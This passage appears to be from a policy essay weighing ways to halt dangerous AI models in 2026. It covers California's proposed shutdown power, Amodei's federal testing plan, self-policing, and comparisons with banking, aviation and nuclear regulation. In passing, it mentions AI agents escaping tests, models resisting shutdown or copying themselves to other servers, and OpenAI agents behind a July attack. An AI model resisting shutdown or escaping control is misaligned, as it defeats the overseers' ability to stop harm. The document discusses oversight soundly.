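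British banks have worked under a similar rule since 2016. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts for days or weeks. The bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the supplier that ran the system. A regulator fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready.

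The fine came five years after the failure. The case was also one of only a few against individuals under the regime, so any effect on other managers probably comes more from the written responsibilities than from the likelihood of a fine. When the Bank of England's regulator surveyed banks and insurers in 2020, about 95% said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. They were answering their own regulator, so this is weak evidence that conduct changed.

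An AI developer could adopt the written list of responsibilities at once. It would have helped OpenAI to know who was responsible for the monitoring in July, when several teams each had part of the information. Enforcement would be harder to copy because a regulator must be able to say what a reasonable manager would have done, and banking regulators have decades of rules and past failures to draw on. A strict regime might also drive cautious people away from the responsible job and leave it to less cautious ones.

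### A state power to shut down models

Governor Newsom's administration proposed a power to stop dangerous models. The proposal appears in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which state officials wrote with advice from four outside experts. Newsom had rejected a similar idea when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The developer would have to act first. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the state would step in only when the developer could not or would not contain a severe danger. Developers would have to plan with the cloud companies that host their models how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test these plans regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

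UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* sets out the rest of the procedure. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to withdraw the order once the danger passed, and the state's emergency office would then investigate what happened. The governor's summary gives the power to "the state" without naming the official who would sign the order.

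Compelling evidence is a high standard to require when a danger can grow quickly. Suppose a ten-day shutdown of the payments agent would cost $20 million and would certainly prevent a failure costing $5 billion. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of failure exceeds 0.4%, but no court would call a 0.4% chance compelling evidence. A lower standard would save more lives and money if officials were wise and well informed, but it would also make it easier for them to punish a company they disliked or close a useful service after a false alarm. Developers could reduce this difficulty by giving officials better information. Under the proposal, licensed testers would send the state their unredacted findings.

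Officials may also hesitate to use such a power, as the US aviation regulator did after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018. The regulator estimated that without a fix, the plane might crash about 15 more times over the life of the fleet, but it let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the plane only in March 2019, three days after the second crash. The regulator had the legal authority, a written estimate of the danger and expert staff. California would have less experience, and the warning signs might be harder to interpret.

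The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature approves them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", Jefferson Public Radio reports. Even if enacted, shutdown authority would do little about models already running on independent servers elsewhere, a limit the proposal acknowledges, according to Al Bayan.

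The European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if necessary, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power applies to models on the European market, so it would be of little use against an agent that escapes from a test in California.

### Amodei's proposal for federal authority

On 30 November, Dario Amodei asked Congress to let the federal government stop models before an emergency. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that much of the danger depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong with a model.

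The head of Anthropic has proposed that government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under his plan, the government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and would give evaluators the same access as employees. They would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors.

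California's proposed power requires evidence of imminent danger, while Amodei's limits could apply to a model that had done nothing wrong. Officials could therefore act earlier under Amodei's plan, but someone would have to choose the limits and decide how good a safeguard must be. Amodei calls his plan an early outline, and press accounts describe no appeals procedure. Companies that obeyed the new rules could still be sued for harm they caused. States could also set stricter rules than Congress, so a federal law would not replace California's.

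Critics disagree about whether Amodei asks for too much or too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Hours after he published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published one calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may resist a new law.

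### The case for letting companies police themselves

President Trump prefers voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. Supporters of this approach can point to how slowly governments act. By the time Bonta sued OpenAI, the company had shut down the models responsible for the July attack and had twice paused and resumed training. Legislators wrote SB 53 only a year before the attack, but its definition of an incident did not cover it.

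Companies also know their systems better than officials do. OpenAI's staff needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing, and a regulator looking at the same traffic from outside would probably have taken longer. A badly designed rule could lead engineers to neglect a new risk because they had to spend months documenting a minor one.

Trump has argued for lighter regulation on the grounds that strict American rules could let China catch up. Amodei partly accepts this concern. He thinks US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve that lead. If a 90-day wait delayed each US model by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of the lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because developers could still sell the model and do other research during the wait.

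Companies are least likely to restrain themselves when controlling their AI systems costs them most. The payments developer would choose a delay only if it cost less than $20 million, while society would benefit from one that cost up to $100 million. Outside rules matter for delays that cost between those two amounts. A rule that also bound the developer's competitor would cut the cost of a delay to $15 million. An agreement between the two companies would do the same, but with more antitrust risk.

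The halts of 2026 show that companies sometimes stop without being ordered to. But those halts lasted weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomes the Accord but thinks a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Anthropic had abandoned its own voluntary commitment to pause in February.

The US nuclear industry has combined self-policing with official power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and privately reports the results to their chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that this did much to improve safety, partly because chief executives were embarrassed to score badly in front of their peers. But managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania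 resisted the institute's criticism for years. They changed course only after the government regulator learned that operators had been asleep in the control room and shut the plant in 1987. The institute then pressed the owner's board to change the company's leadership, and senior executives left.

AI developers share one of the conditions that made peer inspection work, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But electricity companies at the time mostly had regional monopolies and could often pass the cost of safety on to their customers, so they lost little by telling each other about a fault. An AI developer that did the same might help a rival. Peer inspection would therefore probably achieve less in AI, and would depend even more on a regulator with the power to halt a developer's operations.

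### Who gains from a rule

Large developers that ask for regulation may also profit from it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

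Compliance costs favor big companies. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 4% for one with $500 million. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller developers from its main duties. But the governor's summary of the November recommendations calls for minimum standards for all AI developers, though UA.News describes the duties as applying to major ones.

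Anthropic and OpenAI both support export controls, which would help them by holding back Chinese competitors. Amodei's other proposals would restrict Anthropic as well, because the government could block its models and it would have to wait as long as its rivals. That makes his support more credible, but it doesn't show that the limits he has in mind are strict enough. Legislators could test those limits by asking which of Anthropic's past models they would have stopped, and for how long.
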